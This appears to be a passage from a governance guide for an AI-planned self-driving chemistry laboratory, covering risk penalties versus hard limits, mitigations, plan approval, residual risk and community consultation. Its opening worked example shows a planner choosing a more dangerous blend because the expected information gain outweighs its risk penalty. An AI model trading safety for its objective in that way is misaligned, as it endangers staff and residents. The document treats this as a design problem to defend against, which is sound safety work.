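Suppose blend A, tested at 35 °C, offers 3 units of expected information with a 1% chance of boiling over, while blend B must be tested at 55 °C and offers 9 units with a 5% chance. With a risk weight of 100, A scores 2 and B scores 4, so the planner picks the more dangerous blend. If the developers double the weight, A scores 1 and B scores −1, so the planner picks A. But it would still choose a blend C with the same 5% risk as B and 15 units of expected information, because C would score 5.

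A large enough expected gain in information can outweigh a planner's penalty for danger, however heavily that penalty is weighted. The expected gain is often largest for the blends about which the least is known, and the estimates of danger are least reliable for those same blends.

With a hard limit, the planner looks for the most informative experiment that the operating envelope allows. A 40 °C cap rules out B and C, however informative they might be. The cap should apply to something instruments can measure, such as temperature or volume. A rule that the predicted chance of an accident must stay below 1% would depend on the planner's own prediction, which may be wrong.

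Hard limits also exclude some experiments that would have been safe and useful. The planner can flag a promising blend outside the envelope, and a person can decide whether to change the limit. Penalties are still useful for minor harms inside the envelope. The example laboratory could penalize wasted solvent, because occasionally wasting more than a result justifies does little damage.

### The order of mitigations

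The team should start with mitigations that still work when sensors, software and people fail. For physical dangers, that gives the following order:

1. **Substitution.** The laboratory screens flammable solvents, so it can't replace them all. It can rinse its tubing with a water-based cleaner instead of acetone, and use butanol instead of ethanol at night in campaigns where either would do. At 25 °C, a pool of butanol doesn't normally give off enough vapour to ignite. It does irritate the eyes more, so the team has to assess the substitute as well.
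2. **Smaller quantities.** If the laboratory cut each run from 5 ml to 0.5 ml, a night's work would need only 34 ml of solvent. It could then keep 50 ml on the bench instead of 500 ml, which would reduce the air that a spill could make flammable from nearly 7 cubic metres to about 0.7. It would also use 25 litres of solvent a year instead of 250. The chemists would have to confirm that they can still measure such small samples accurately.
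3. **Physical interlocks.** An interlock is a device that prevents a dangerous action or stops it automatically. A thermal fuse can cut off the heater at 45 °C even if the control software has crashed, and a door switch can stop the arm when someone reaches in. Interlocks can fail or jam, and staff sometimes bypass them, so they need regular tests.
4. **Software limits.** These can cover things that a fuse can't, such as forbidden combinations of solvents. But an update can introduce a bug, and anyone with the right password can change them. *Safe-SDL* recommends keeping the most critical checks in a small program that developers can verify mathematically, separate from the planner.
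5. **Human approval.** A person may notice a danger that nobody wrote a rule for. People also get tired, trust the machine or have other work to do, so the laboratory shouldn't depend on approval to prevent a fire.

The laboratory will probably need several of these mitigations together. For example, having a person approve the plans doesn't justify keeping ten times as much solvent on the bench as the work requires.

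The order of mitigations changes for other kinds of harm. Tobias and Wahab note that small quantities limit the scale of most chemical accidents but may not limit the spread of an escaped organism, because it can multiply. For organisms, containment or the use of a strain that can't survive outside the laboratory matters more. For deliberate misuse, human approval moves close to the top, because a thermal fuse can't detect what somebody intends to do with the results.

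### Approving 50,000 plans a year

Tobias and Wahab give human approval a much larger role. They recommend that people who understand the work review and approve all experimental plans and all code to be run, and that the system then prevent any changes to the approved versions. They also ask developers to make the review easier by providing visual symbols and short plain-language summaries.

In the example laboratory, approving every run would be impractical. At two minutes each, 50,000 reviews would take about 1,670 hours, roughly one full-time job. But the runs continue through the night, and the planner can't choose the next run until it has the previous result. The university would need about five reviewers working in shifts, or the machine would have to stop whenever nobody was available.

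The reviews would probably not be very good either. If one plan in 10,000 were dangerous, each of the five reviewers would see about one a year, among thousands of harmless ones. After approving every plan for months, a reviewer may barely read the dangerous one. *Safe-SDL* also warns that too much information makes human supervisors less vigilant.

The best reply is that a "plan" can mean the plan for a whole campaign. Tobias and Wahab mainly want a knowledgeable person to remain responsible for what the machine does, partly because no legal system holds machines liable for damage. That person could approve the operating limits and a fixed program for mixing, heating and measuring a blend. Each run would then change only the proportions and conditions in that program, and separate software would check them against the limits. A chemist could check all 165 permitted combinations in less than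 28 hours, at ten minutes each.

This works for the example laboratory because every run can use the same program. It wouldn't work for an agent that writes new code for each experiment, since the new code could do something nobody had considered. In that case, the laboratory should follow the recommendation literally and slow the machine to a pace at which people can read what they approve.

The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the planner alone. If the planner misidentifies a bottle's contents as ethanol, its plain-language summary will repeat the mistake. Separate software should produce the summary from the commands the equipment will receive, and a barcode scan should confirm what is in each bottle.

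### Who accepts the remaining risk

After choosing its mitigations, the team can compare the residual risk with an official benchmark. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most an activity may impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For risks between these levels, the organisation has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means adopting further safeguards unless their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

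Suppose a fire on the bench would have a 1% chance of killing a particular resident in the nearest flat. That resident's yearly risk of being killed by a fire from the broken bottle is then 1 in a million if the layers are independent, and 1 in 20,000 if they share a sensor. The second risk is below the upper limit, but the university could hardly defend it when a second sensor costs a few hundred pounds.

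Chambers and Pearson found that many fuel sites had not properly described the risk they considered tolerable. They ask sites to state clearly what the harm is, who could suffer it, and whether the risk figure refers to one accident scenario, one person or a whole population. An individual risk of 1 in a million may look negligible to each of 200 residents, but the university also has to consider a single fire that could kill several people at once.

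The benchmark isn't enough to make the decision. The calculation depends on estimates that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and one overlooked cause could add more risk than all the listed ones combined. Even an exact figure wouldn't account for who benefits. The researchers get the data, but part of the fire risk falls on residents who never chose to live beside an unattended laboratory. The residents might reasonably object to a very small risk if the university could avoid it by running experiments only during the day, or accept a larger one for research they considered important.

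In the example, a senior university officer with authority over the building and the budget should decide whether to sign for the residual risk. The head of the laboratory shouldn't decide, because a refusal would delay the laboratory's own work. Before the officer decides, the independent panel should check the calculations and hear from the people who would bear the harm. The officer should record the estimate, its main uncertainties, the safeguards the university rejected and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The officer's acceptance should have an expiry date, so that unattended running stops unless somebody renews the acceptance.

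## Choosing who takes part and in what form

Before the university officer signs off on the remaining risk at the example laboratory, somebody has to consult the people who would bear it. The residents of the nearby flats are the obvious people to ask, but several harms on the team's list would reach others first. The team can identify them by tracing each harm from the bench to the first person it would affect.

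### Following each harm to a person

The robot arm drains used solvent into a waste bottle, a technician carries the full bottle to a store, a contractor collects it, and workers at a treatment plant pour the solvent in with other waste. If somebody mislabels the bottle, the person hurt may be at that plant, weeks later and miles from the university.

| Harm | How it would reach people | Who would bear it |
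|---|---|---|
| Burns, or breathing in vapour | Refilling bottles and clearing up broken vials | Technicians and doctoral students |
| Cuts, or contact with spilled solvent | Emptying bins in the evening, without training on the robot | Cleaners |
| Fire and smoke | Spread from the laboratory to the flats | Neighbours, especially those who can't leave quickly |
| Injury while fighting a fire | Entering a room without knowing what is stored there, or that the arm may move when power returns | Fire crews |
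| A reaction in the waste | A wrong label, or two wastes that shouldn't mix | Waste handlers |
| Noise and fumes | The extraction fan, which runs all night and vents near the flats | Neighbours |
| A false result | A manufacturer adopts a blend that the laboratory wrongly reported as hard to ignite | Factory workers and customers |
| Misuse | A remote user learns which blend ignites most easily, or the planner does something harmful online | Strangers |

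Cleaners are easy to miss because they often work for a contractor and arrive after the researchers have gone home. Strangers can't be identified in advance, and they face little risk while the planner's network access is so limited, but the risk would rise if the university opened remote access. For the language model that argues with people online, strangers are the people most affected, and the forum's moderators may be the best people to speak for them.

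The team will still leave people out. It can ask everyone on the list who else the laboratory might harm, and continue until nobody names anyone new. Someone outside the laboratory should review any decision to exclude a group, because a shorter list means less work for the team. The list should also name who will speak for people who can't take part, such as young children and next year's tenants.

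### Knowledge, fairness and acceptance

In 1990, the political scientist Daniel Fiorino gave three reasons for public participation. People outside the expert group may know things that the experts don't, may have a right to a say in risks that others impose on them, and may be readier to accept a decision they helped to make. Beierle and Cayford, who studied environmental decisions in the United States, divide the goals more finely: bringing public values into decisions, improving the quality of decisions, resolving conflict, building trust in institutions and informing the public.

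Each of Fiorino's reasons leads to a different list of participants. If the university wants better knowledge, it should start with the technician, the cleaners, the local fire crew and the waste contractor. A cleaner may know that people prop the fire door open on hot evenings. A few well-placed people are enough for this purpose, and they don't need to be representative of a larger group.

Fairness is a reason to include the people who would bear the most risk and gain the least, here the 200 residents. It matters whether the residents who take part are typical. A retired engineer with free evenings may not share the worries of a nurse who sleeps during the day or a family with a baby, so the university may have to pay for childcare or an interpreter to help a wider range of residents take part.

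If the university mainly wants the project to be accepted, it will tend to invite people who could delay it, such as local councillors, the landlord and the head of the residents' association. It will tend to leave out the cleaners, because they have little power to object.

Acceptance can be useful. Newig, Kochskämper and colleagues (2017), in *Can participation improve environmental governance?*, compared three cases and found that the most effective plans came from a well-run process with two-way discussion, in which participants promised to act. But making acceptance the goal can distort the process. *Rejecting acceptance*, a paper about public dialogue on self-driving vehicles, criticises the assumption that greater awareness leads people to accept a technology and then adopt it. That assumption treats people as users rather than citizens. Participation has not failed if residents study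 the evidence and still refuse night running.

### Arnstein's ladder and its critics

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American who had worked on federal urban programmes, ranked forms of participation by how much power they give to citizens. Her ladder has eight rungs, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023), a British study of participation in AI companies, reproduces in three groups:

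- **No power:** manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to manage or "cure" people's opinions.
- **Tokenism:** informing, consultation and placation. People can hear and speak, but officials still decide.
- **Citizen power:** partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

At the example laboratory, putting a leaflet through residents' doors would count as informing. Giving one friendly resident a committee seat would probably be placation, and agreeing that the laboratory needs residents' consent to run at night would be delegated power. Arnstein put consultation among the token forms because officials can ask for opinions and then ignore them. It is therefore better to use "consultation" only for asking affected parties or the public before a decision is made, when their views can still change it.

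Critics dispute that a higher rung on Arnstein's ladder is always better. The International Association for Public Participation uses five levels (inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower) and matches each to a purpose without ranking them. The Ada Lovelace Institute takes the same view in its own framework. In health care, Jonathan Tritter and Alison McCallum argued in 2006 that Arnstein's focus on power neglects how well a process works and how much involvement people want. Arnstein herself accepted some of the ladder's limits, noting that neither citizens nor officials are a uniform group.

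Some evidence supports the critics. *A foot in the door?*, a study of a citizens' panel in Luxembourg, found that people with more exposure to the panel were more willing to join such panels and more in favour of holding them, but slightly less in favour of making their decisions binding. Luxembourg's residents trust their elected institutions more than most people do, so people elsewhere may want panels to have more power.

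The right level of participation depends on why someone is taking part. A fire crew needs accurate information and a chance to correct the emergency plan, but has no reason to want control of the laboratory. The residents have a stronger claim to power over whether the laboratory runs at night, because the university would be imposing that risk on them in their homes.

### Seven forms of participation

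| Form | Size | Duration | Typical cost | What it does well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written public comment | Anyone who replies | Often 30 to 60 days | Staff time | Reaches specialists and strangers nobody thought to invite | Organised groups dominate, and there is no discussion |
| Lay members on a review committee | One or a few seats | Terms of several years | Fees and expenses | Puts an outsider in the room for every decision | Experts outnumber them, and they may come to think like the experts |
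| Community advisory board | About 10 to 20 | Regular meetings for years | Thousands of pounds a year | Builds up knowledge of one site and can respond to changes | The host picks agreeable members or ignores their advice |
| Citizens' jury | 34 on average | About four days over five weeks | £60,000 to £200,000 | Gives an informed judgement from a cross-section of the public | The organiser frames the question, and the jury then disbands |
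| Consensus conference | About 15 | Three weekends over three to four months | High | Lets citizens choose the questions and the experts | Pressure to agree can hide real differences |
| Social scientist in the laboratory | One, working with the team | About 12 weeks | About three months' salary | Catches design choices while they are easy to change | Represents nobody outside, and relies on the team's goodwill |
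| Shared decision rights | A few representatives of each party | As long as the agreement lasts | Mediation, plus legal and technical advice | Gives affected parties real power | Deadlock, or representatives who don't speak for their group |

Only the jury's cost comes from published prices. The others are rough estimates from the staff and meetings each form needs.

Written comments are cheap to collect, but their number is a poor measure of public opinion. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments a US regulator received in 2017 on rules for internet providers were fake. The laboratory should therefore read comments for arguments and information, and not count them as votes.

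Some committees that review biology research already include lay members. The NIH guidelines on genetic engineering require a biosafety committee to have at least five members, including two from outside the institution who represent the local community. These two can raise a problem that the others missed, but they can't win a vote on their own. The institution may also choose a retired scientist who sees the work much as its own staff do.

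An advisory board lets more outsiders take part and learn about the site over time. Paying 12 members £75 for each of six meetings would cost £5,400 a year. The university would also need to pay a chair and an independent engineer, because residents who rely on the laboratory's own staff for explanations can't easily challenge them.

A citizens' jury brings together ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, to hear evidence and answer a question. The OECD counted 115 citizens' juries and 19 consensus conferences. *How much does a citizens' jury cost?*, by the British participation charity Involve, gives the price range and describes two smaller juries, with 19 members in Belfast and 23 in Jersey.

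A jury would be a poor fit for the example laboratory, even if the university could afford it. In a city of 300,000, a lottery for 34 places would probably pick none of the 200 residents. Juries are also slow to organise. According to the OECD, nearly half of the deliberative processes with known preparation times needed at least 12 weeks before the first meeting. The laboratory would complete about 11,500 runs in 12 weeks, so a jury couldn't respond in time to a new planner or a near miss.

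The jury's narrow question can also be a problem, and Involve lists top-down framing among the method's weaknesses. If the university asks what conditions should apply to night running, the jury may never discuss whether the laboratory should be near housing. In a consensus conference, by contrast, citizens control every phase, from framing the topic to choosing and questioning the witnesses (Klüver, 2025). Involve's *Consensus Conference* rates the cost as high, partly because the final event needs room for the press and public. Health Canada adds that policymakers should report publicly how they used the results.

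Erik Fisher of Arizona State University developed a different approach. A social scientist spends about 12 weeks in a laboratory and regularly asks the researchers what they are deciding, what else they could do and who might be affected. These questions could reveal that a student has set the arm to its fastest speed just to finish a thesis chapter. The approach can't replace asking the neighbours, since everyone in the conversation works in the laboratory.

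With shared decision rights, affected parties can approve, refuse or stop an activity. The university can't hand over its legal duty to keep people safe, so it should let residents tighten the operating envelope or halt night running, but not relax a safety limit. Representatives also need a way to report back to the people they speak for. Otherwise, six residents may accept an agreement that the other 194 don't know about.

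### Beierle's 239 cases

The main comparative evidence comes from environmental decisions, such as cleaning up polluted land or planning the use of a river. Beierle (2000), in *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*, selected 239 cases that described public participation in enough detail from more than 1,800 American case studies. Three researchers coded over 100 features of each case. They judged the quality of the outcome by up to eight criteria, including whether the decision was more cost-effective than a likely alternative and whether participants added information or new ideas.

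Of the 172 cases with enough information to score, 117 had high-quality outcomes. The more intensive forms did better:

| Form | Cases scored | High-quality outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Public meetings and hearings | About 31 | 16 (about half) |
| Advisory committees that did not seek consensus | 41 | 26 (63%) |
| Advisory committees that sought consensus | 54 | 37 (69%) |
| Negotiation or mediation | 47 | 38 (81%) |

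The knowledge argument also finds support here. Of the 58 cases with evidence on the point, participants added important information in 49.

Three of the hazardous sites in the survey suggest why the form of participation matters. At the Lipari landfill in New Jersey, the Environmental Protection Agency tightly controlled the agenda of its public meetings, and residents without technical help contributed little. At Fernald, a former nuclear weapons plant in Ohio, an advisory committee worked towards consensus for two years with help from outside consultants. The Department of Energy credited the committee's clean-up plan with saving more than $2 billion. But having a committee does not guarantee influence. The one at Fort Ord in California was not supposed to recommend policy, its members had little access to expertise, and the dispute continued.

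These scores are weaker evidence than they look. Of the 172 cases, 72 were scored on a single criterion, and cases were usually compared with a hypothetical alternative. Beierle acknowledges that consensus processes also tend to last longer, have more money and attract more committed people. He cites earlier work that treated agreement itself as a sign that all sides had gained. If the coders did the same, negotiation would score well partly by definition.

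In about 40% of the cases with information on participants' technical knowledge, most participants had significant knowledge, and only about 15% of cases involved people with little or none. The results may not apply to a board of residents who have never read a chemical safety sheet, unless the university pays for independent advice.

Beierle checked for bias by comparing 118 cases whose authors had a connection to the process, or had picked it to illustrate success or failure, with 87 that had neither problem. The two groups' scores differed only slightly. However, this check can't detect failures that nobody wrote up.

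### The 307 cases and the authorities behind them

Newig, Jager and colleagues, a German-led team, later built a larger and more careful database, described in *Learning in participatory environmental governance* (2019). They found more than 2,000 cases in Western democracies, identified 639 with enough detail to code, and drew a random sample of 307. Three trained readers coded each case separately, scoring the environmental standard of each decision from −4 to 4, where 0 meant business as usual and 4 came close to the best possible result.

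Jager, Newig and colleagues (2020), in *Pathways to Implementation*, found that participation generally went with higher environmental standards, particularly when people communicated intensively and had some power over the decision. But Jager, Challies and colleagues (2019), in the earlier *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?*, found that most of the correlations between participation and environmental outcomes largely disappeared once they accounted for what the public authority already wanted. Authorities that favoured strong environmental protection also tended to run more intensive participation.

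The same selection effect could mislead anyone comparing laboratories. A university that gives its neighbours a real say would probably have bought a second vapour sensor anyway. If its laboratory has fewer fires, the neighbours' involvement may be only part of the reason.

Even under this test, decisions were stronger where participants had power to shape them, and the result held in the team's later analysis of 305 cases. In the 2019 study of learning, which did not control for the authority's goals, an increase of one standard deviation in delegated power went with a modest rise in environmental standards, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Jager, Challies and colleagues also found that good representation of citizens helped in disputes over where to put a facility, the cases most like a laboratory near flats.

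In the study of learning, decisions scored an average of only 1.09 out of 4 for using local knowledge and new ideas. Structured methods, such as professional facilitation, were associated with greater use of what people contributed, while more communication without these methods was associated with less. The example laboratory would therefore do better to pay for a good facilitator than to hold twice as many meetings.

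Neither database can show how much participation would reduce injuries at a laboratory. Both depend on cases that somebody chose to publish. In those cases, an authority had usually decided how far to involve people, and many participants had volunteered. Volunteers who attend every meeting may have more time, confidence or anger than neighbours who stay at home.

### Participation in commercial AI laboratories

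Companies may have less reason than public authorities to involve outsiders. In 2022 and early 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed nine people from the AI industry and three experts in participation. The interviewees named 19 methods that might count as participatory, but companies used them rarely and without a common standard. One practitioner said of their own company that "the public doesn't meaningfully participate."

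Consultation was the most common form of participation, and companies often consulted specialists in law, education or health instead of the public. In one large company, these specialists signed confidentiality agreements and the company owned the results. The practitioners attributed the limited participation to a shortage of time and money, their separation from product teams, fear of exploiting the people they consulted, and a lack of commercial reward.

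Twelve interviews can reveal obstacles but can't show how common they are. The practitioners interviewed were already involved in participation, so the average AI developer may do even less. But some were reluctant to discuss projects in detail, and companies may have done more than they disclosed. AI companies have also changed a great deal since the interviews.

Interviewees found it especially hard to consult people about general-purpose models, which have no single use to discuss. A self-driving laboratory can do this more easily, because it can use its operating envelope to ask specific questions about solvents, volumes and hours instead of a vague one about AI. A private laboratory might still refuse to reveal which materials it is testing, but it should at least tell neighbours and fire crews about the hazards. It can usually do so without disclosing the purpose of the research.

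### Consultations on autonomous laboratories so far

A search in late 2026 found no public consultation specifically about autonomous laboratories, although it could easily have missed a small local one. The discussions it found involved experts. *ThinkFactory 2025* (2025) reports on a three-hour online workshop with more than 50 participants, who discussed AI, data, robotics and the software that coordinates them. Their priorities included clearer benchmarks and better access for experimental scientists. *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* (Canty, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) is a workshop report by researchers, and the "democratization" in its title refers to opening the technology to more researchers.

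*Ethics of Autonomous Experimental Systems* (2025) draws on interviews with scientists in the New York area about automating their work. The scientists considered factors such as cost, the need for people to validate experiments, and whether colleagues would trust machine-generated molecules and materials. These views are useful, but people who live near a laboratory might care more about its ventilation fan.

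Titirici Group's *Great Exhibition Road Festival 2026* (2026) describes a stand where researchers demonstrated laboratory automation to the public. This was outreach, since no decision depended on what the visitors thought.

Britain already has organisations that could run a proper consultation. Sciencewise, a programme for public dialogue on science and technology, covers subjects including AI and genome editing, according to its director (Weeks, 2026). NatCen's *People's Vision for R&D* describes a public dialogue about how far people should be involved in research and development generally. People would still need to be asked specifically about machines that choose and run their own experiments, possibly near homes and at night.

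### A board for the example laboratory

The example laboratory should set up a community advisory board and give its resident members a share in one decision. The board could have 12 members: six residents, two technicians or doctoral students, a cleaner, a firefighter, a worker from the waste contractor and an independent chair. The university would choose the residents by lot from volunteers, with places reserved for different parts of the building. It would pay any member whose employer doesn't cover their time.

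All 12 would examine the hazard list and advise on the operating envelope. Only the six residents would vote on unattended night running, and a majority of them could refuse or suspend it. The cleaner and the technicians should instead be able to refuse unsafe work and raise concerns without going through the head of the laboratory.

The university may worry that residents will refuse for poor reasons. If they do, the laboratory loses about 25,000 runs a year but can continue by day. The loss to the research is real but bearable, and the university can return with a better proposal. If the residents agree, the independent panel and the responsible officer must still approve, so the board can't approve an unsafe plan on its own.

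People who use the results, and members of the public who might be harmed by misuse, need another way to take part. The laboratory could invite written comments on its published assessment. A national funder could pay for a citizens' jury on whether unattended laboratories should be located near housing. The cost would be easier to justify if the jury's conclusion applied to 50 laboratories instead of one.

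## Running a consultation that can change the experiment

The advisory board at the example laboratory can change the experiment only if the university consults it before everything is decided. Monckton Chambers' *R Moseley v LB Haringey* (2014) sets out the four Gunning criteria, by which English courts judge public consultations. A consultation has to come early enough to influence the outcome, give enough reasons for the proposal that people can respond intelligently, and allow them adequate time. The decision-maker then has to take the responses into account conscientiously.

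The UK Supreme Court applied these criteria in 2014 to a consultation by the London borough of Haringey. The council had asked residents about cutting council tax support as if reduced government funding made the cuts inevitable. It could instead have raised council tax, spent less on other services or used its reserves, according to Legal Action Group's *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC*. The court found the consultation unlawful but did not order a second one because it thought that would be disproportionate, as Local Government Lawyer's *Haringey Council Tax Benefit consultation unlawful, Supreme Court rules* reported.

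A university that volunteers to consult its neighbours may not have to meet these criteria. In 2025 the Court of Appeal decided that a public authority is not necessarily bound by them when it voluntarily seeks views on a fairly settled proposal (Administrative Court Blog, *Seeking views on “sufficiently crystallised” proposals will not always engage Gunning requirements*, 2025). The example university should therefore promise in writing to follow the criteria.

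### A ten-week timetable

The university could run the whole consultation in ten weeks, while builders are still fitting out the laboratory.

| Weeks | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The university publishes the decisions still open and names who will make each one |
| 2 to 4 | An independent engineer prepares the information, and the board's chair recruits participants |
| 5 to 7 | The board meets for one evening a week, and anyone else can send written comments |
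| 8 and 9 | The decision-makers consider each concern and write a reply |
| 10 | The board checks that the draft decision record describes its concerns correctly, and the university publishes it |

The open decisions might include where the extraction fan vents, how much solvent stays on the bench overnight, who answers alarms, which uses the laboratory will refuse, and what it must prove before it runs at night. The university should also say which decisions are closed, such as the choice of building, which belonged in an earlier round. The responsible officer makes most of the open decisions, but night running also needs the agreement of the panel and the residents.

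Britain's Sciencewise programme similarly requires its public dialogues to have clear links to a policy decision and a clear understanding of who will listen to the results, according to the Government Science and Engineering blog's *Sciencewise bringing the public voice into science and policy making* (2026). A Swiss assembly in November 2025 had no such link, and no authority had to respond to its proposals. Its 40 members spent four days writing 20 proposals on AI, which they presented "in the hope that they will be well received", according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

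The engineer's information should cover the plan and its alternatives, including running only in the daytime and doing smaller experiments. One person who favours night running and one who opposes it should check the text before the board sees it.

Recruitment can be hard. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses; 734 people answered a questionnaire and 177 volunteered for all four days. At that rate, letters to the 200 residents near the example laboratory would produce five volunteers for six resident seats. More would probably come forward, because neighbours have more at stake and three evenings are easier to spare than four days, but the chair should also knock on doors.

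People who volunteer differ from those who don't. In Switzerland, 49.2% of the volunteers had a degree, compared with 44.0% of everyone who answered the questionnaire. The organisers used a weighted lottery to correct this, and 37.5% of the final group had a degree. But a lottery can't correct for differences between the people who replied and the nine in ten who didn't.

In a recent consultation, Nesta, a British innovation foundation, paid participants £70 for three and a half hours online (£20 an hour) and £90 in person, with the extra to cover travel. The £75 a meeting suggested for the advisory board is similar.

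### How the public assessed Magic Notes

Nesta paid people to assess Magic Notes, an AI tool made by Beam that transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports that 137 people took part in 18 small groups in September and October 2025. Of these, 101 broadly reflected the British public and 36 were receiving social care.

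An independent expert first assessed the tool, and Nesta turned the findings into short videos. The groups watched the videos, took a quiz to check their understanding of the tool, and discussed its benefits, risks and possible safeguards. In half of the sessions, participants also questioned an expert. Nesta polled participants along the way to see how their opinions changed.

Among the general public, 74% thought the benefits outweighed the risks and 11% disagreed. When participants chose up to three safeguards that mattered most to them, 89% included human oversight. They worried that overworked social workers would stop checking the summaries. Nesta's recommendations to Beam included refresher training, features that encourage careful checking, and a role for people receiving care in testing the tool. Beam replied to each recommendation and welcomed them all.

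That is less impressive than it sounds, because Beam said it was already working on many of them. Several groups complained that the consultation had come too late, since more than 100 councils were already piloting the tool. Trust that public bodies would use AI responsibly rose from 46% to 58% during the sessions, but without a comparison group Nesta couldn't tell how much of the rise came from discussion and how much from the videos. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used control groups when it consulted 202 people across the United States and 52 from Colorado about that state's AI law (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*).

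People can still remain unconvinced under Nesta's method. In an earlier trial, 144 people assessed Consult, a government tool that sorts responses to public consultations. Only 45% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, while 29% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, according to Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025). More than three-quarters were still concerned that somebody could manipulate the model, even after hearing what the developers planned to do about it.

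The Magic Notes discussions also brought out things that the polls missed. People receiving care answered the polls much as everyone else did, although a group of 36 is too small to reveal modest differences. In the discussions, they were more likely to mention mistakes in the notes that social workers already write by hand, and they asked to help check the AI's summaries. The example laboratory should therefore record people's reasons as well as their votes. Board members should vote privately before and after the discussion, and spend part of each evening without university staff in the room.

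### Publishing the answer and returning at the next gate

After the meetings, the university publishes a decision record that lists each concern, what the university decided and why. Nesta's reports similarly print the developer's replies to public concerns. Beam's replies mostly describe intentions without deadlines, so the laboratory should also name a person responsible for each promise and a date for checking it.

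The board meets again at the gate for unattended running, where the six residents vote. By then the laboratory has been running during the day for a while, so the board can compare what the university promised with what happened. It should see the number of false alarms, the noise measured in the flats, and every near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not).

Oldervoll, Asenova and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance on the application of the precautionary principle in the EU*, recommend bringing the original participants back to consider new knowledge when a risk is highly uncertain. The Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023) asks AI teams in a British government department to engage the people affected during design, development and deployment. Returning participants will remember what the university told them, but some tenants will move away, and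 long-serving members may grow too comfortable with the staff. The chair should fill empty seats by lot and give each new member the full decision record.

### Questions residents can answer

Very broad questions produce answers that are hard to use. In November 2025, Stanford and six companies brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. The guiding questions were how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them (Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*). Participants were cautious about medical and financial uses, but more open to them if a person had to approve an action before the agent completed it (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*). These answers may help companies design many different products, but they wouldn't help a university decide whether a robot arm should handle acetone overnight.

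Questions about the operating envelope can be much more specific. Engineers should first work out the practical consequences of each option, so that residents understand what they are choosing between.

| Limit | A poor question | A better question |
|---|---|---|
| Night running | Is a fire frequency of 0.0001 a year tolerable? | Should the laboratory run only by day, run at night for a three-month trial, or run every night? What would you need to see first? |
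| Storage | Is 500 ml the correct bench limit? | Would you prefer 100 ml on the bench if somebody then had to refill it about three times a night? |
| Alarms | At what vapour concentration should the alarm sound? | Would you accept a false alarm in your flat once a month if it meant an earlier warning of a real leak? |
| Acceptable uses | Do you support research into safer solvents? | Which uses would justify the risk to you, and which should the laboratory refuse? |

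The question about safer solvents is easy to understand but leads people towards "yes", just as "Would you accept a fire hazard while you sleep?" would lead them towards "no". The chair can test the wording by asking a few people from another building to explain each question in their own words.

Risk figures need similar care. "One fire in 10,000 years" can sound like a promise that nothing will happen for 10,000 years. It is clearer to say that if 10,000 laboratories like this one ran for a year, about one would have a fire caused by a broken bottle. The engineer should also explain how uncertain the estimate is and what such a fire could do to the flats.

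Each evening should end with a question about what the university has failed to ask. The Swiss participants chose their own topics, starting with eight groups of issues and reducing them to five. The example laboratory needs answers to particular questions, but a fixed list might never reveal that people prop the fire door open.

### Secret and dangerous information

A company that pays for runs may want to keep its solvents secret, and nobody should publish a recipe for the blend that ignites most easily. The Turing guidance acknowledges that openness can conflict with protecting sensitive information. The university can reduce this conflict by giving each group the information it needs for its role.

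Residents need to know the types of hazard, the largest quantities on site, the working hours, the worst plausible accident and how they would hear about it. They should also know who pays for the work and its general purpose. The laboratory can disclose all of this without revealing a formula. The fire crew needs the names and locations of the chemicals, in confidence if necessary. Neighbours of a biology laboratory could learn what kind of organism it modifies, whether the organism can infect people and how staff contain it, without seeing the genetic sequence.

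A small vetted panel could examine the rest. It might include a fire engineer, a chemist from another university and a specialist in misuse. They would see the exact blends and the security test results, then tell the board whether the public summary is accurate and whether the hidden details make the risk worse. Passwords and unfixed security flaws should go only to people whose jobs require them.

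Nesta's independent expert did a similar job for Magic Notes, but relied on information from its developer, Beam. Most of it came from Beam's technical tests and from self-reported surveys and interviews in more than 50 pilots. Beam also reviewed the video scripts for accuracy and balance. An expert who relies on the developer can easily miss whatever the developer left out. The laboratory's panel should choose which records to inspect and visit the room. The company could correct errors and ask the panel to withhold a secret, but the panel would decide. It would publish the number of items it withheld, the general reason for each, and a date for reconsidering them.

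This still makes the consultation less legitimate, because residents have to rely on people who know more than they do, and a panel member who objects can't fully explain why. Letting residents choose one member would help, but that person would have to keep the same secrets from them. If a hidden fact would probably change the residents' answer, they haven't given informed agreement. The university then has to reveal more, drop that part of the work, or admit that experts made the decision without the public's agreement.

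### The cost of delay

Consultation can take a lot of time from research. If the university finished the room and then left the arm idle for ten weeks while it consulted, the loss would be:

50,000 runs a year × 10/52 ≈ 9,600 runs

If the same ten weeks of consultation took place during construction, the university would lose no runs, because the laboratory wouldn't be operating yet. If it missed that opportunity, it could still run the laboratory by day while it consulted about running it at night, and would lose only about 4,800 runs.

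Repeated consultation could be a bigger problem. If the laboratory changed its planner three times a year and stopped for ten weeks each time, it would be idle for 30 weeks out of 52. The delays would also hurt people outside the university, such as factory workers who would wait longer for a safer solvent. Oldervoll and colleagues accept that public engagement is slow and expensive, and some of the people they consulted thought certain questions were unsuitable for it. In their Bulgarian case study on genetically modified organisms, public pressure led to decisions that seemed politically opportunistic.

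The laboratory can avoid most of these stoppages by continuing with the old planner, within the approved envelope, while people consider the new one. The independent panel can handle changes that don't affect the risk to anyone outside the laboratory, and only has to inform the board.

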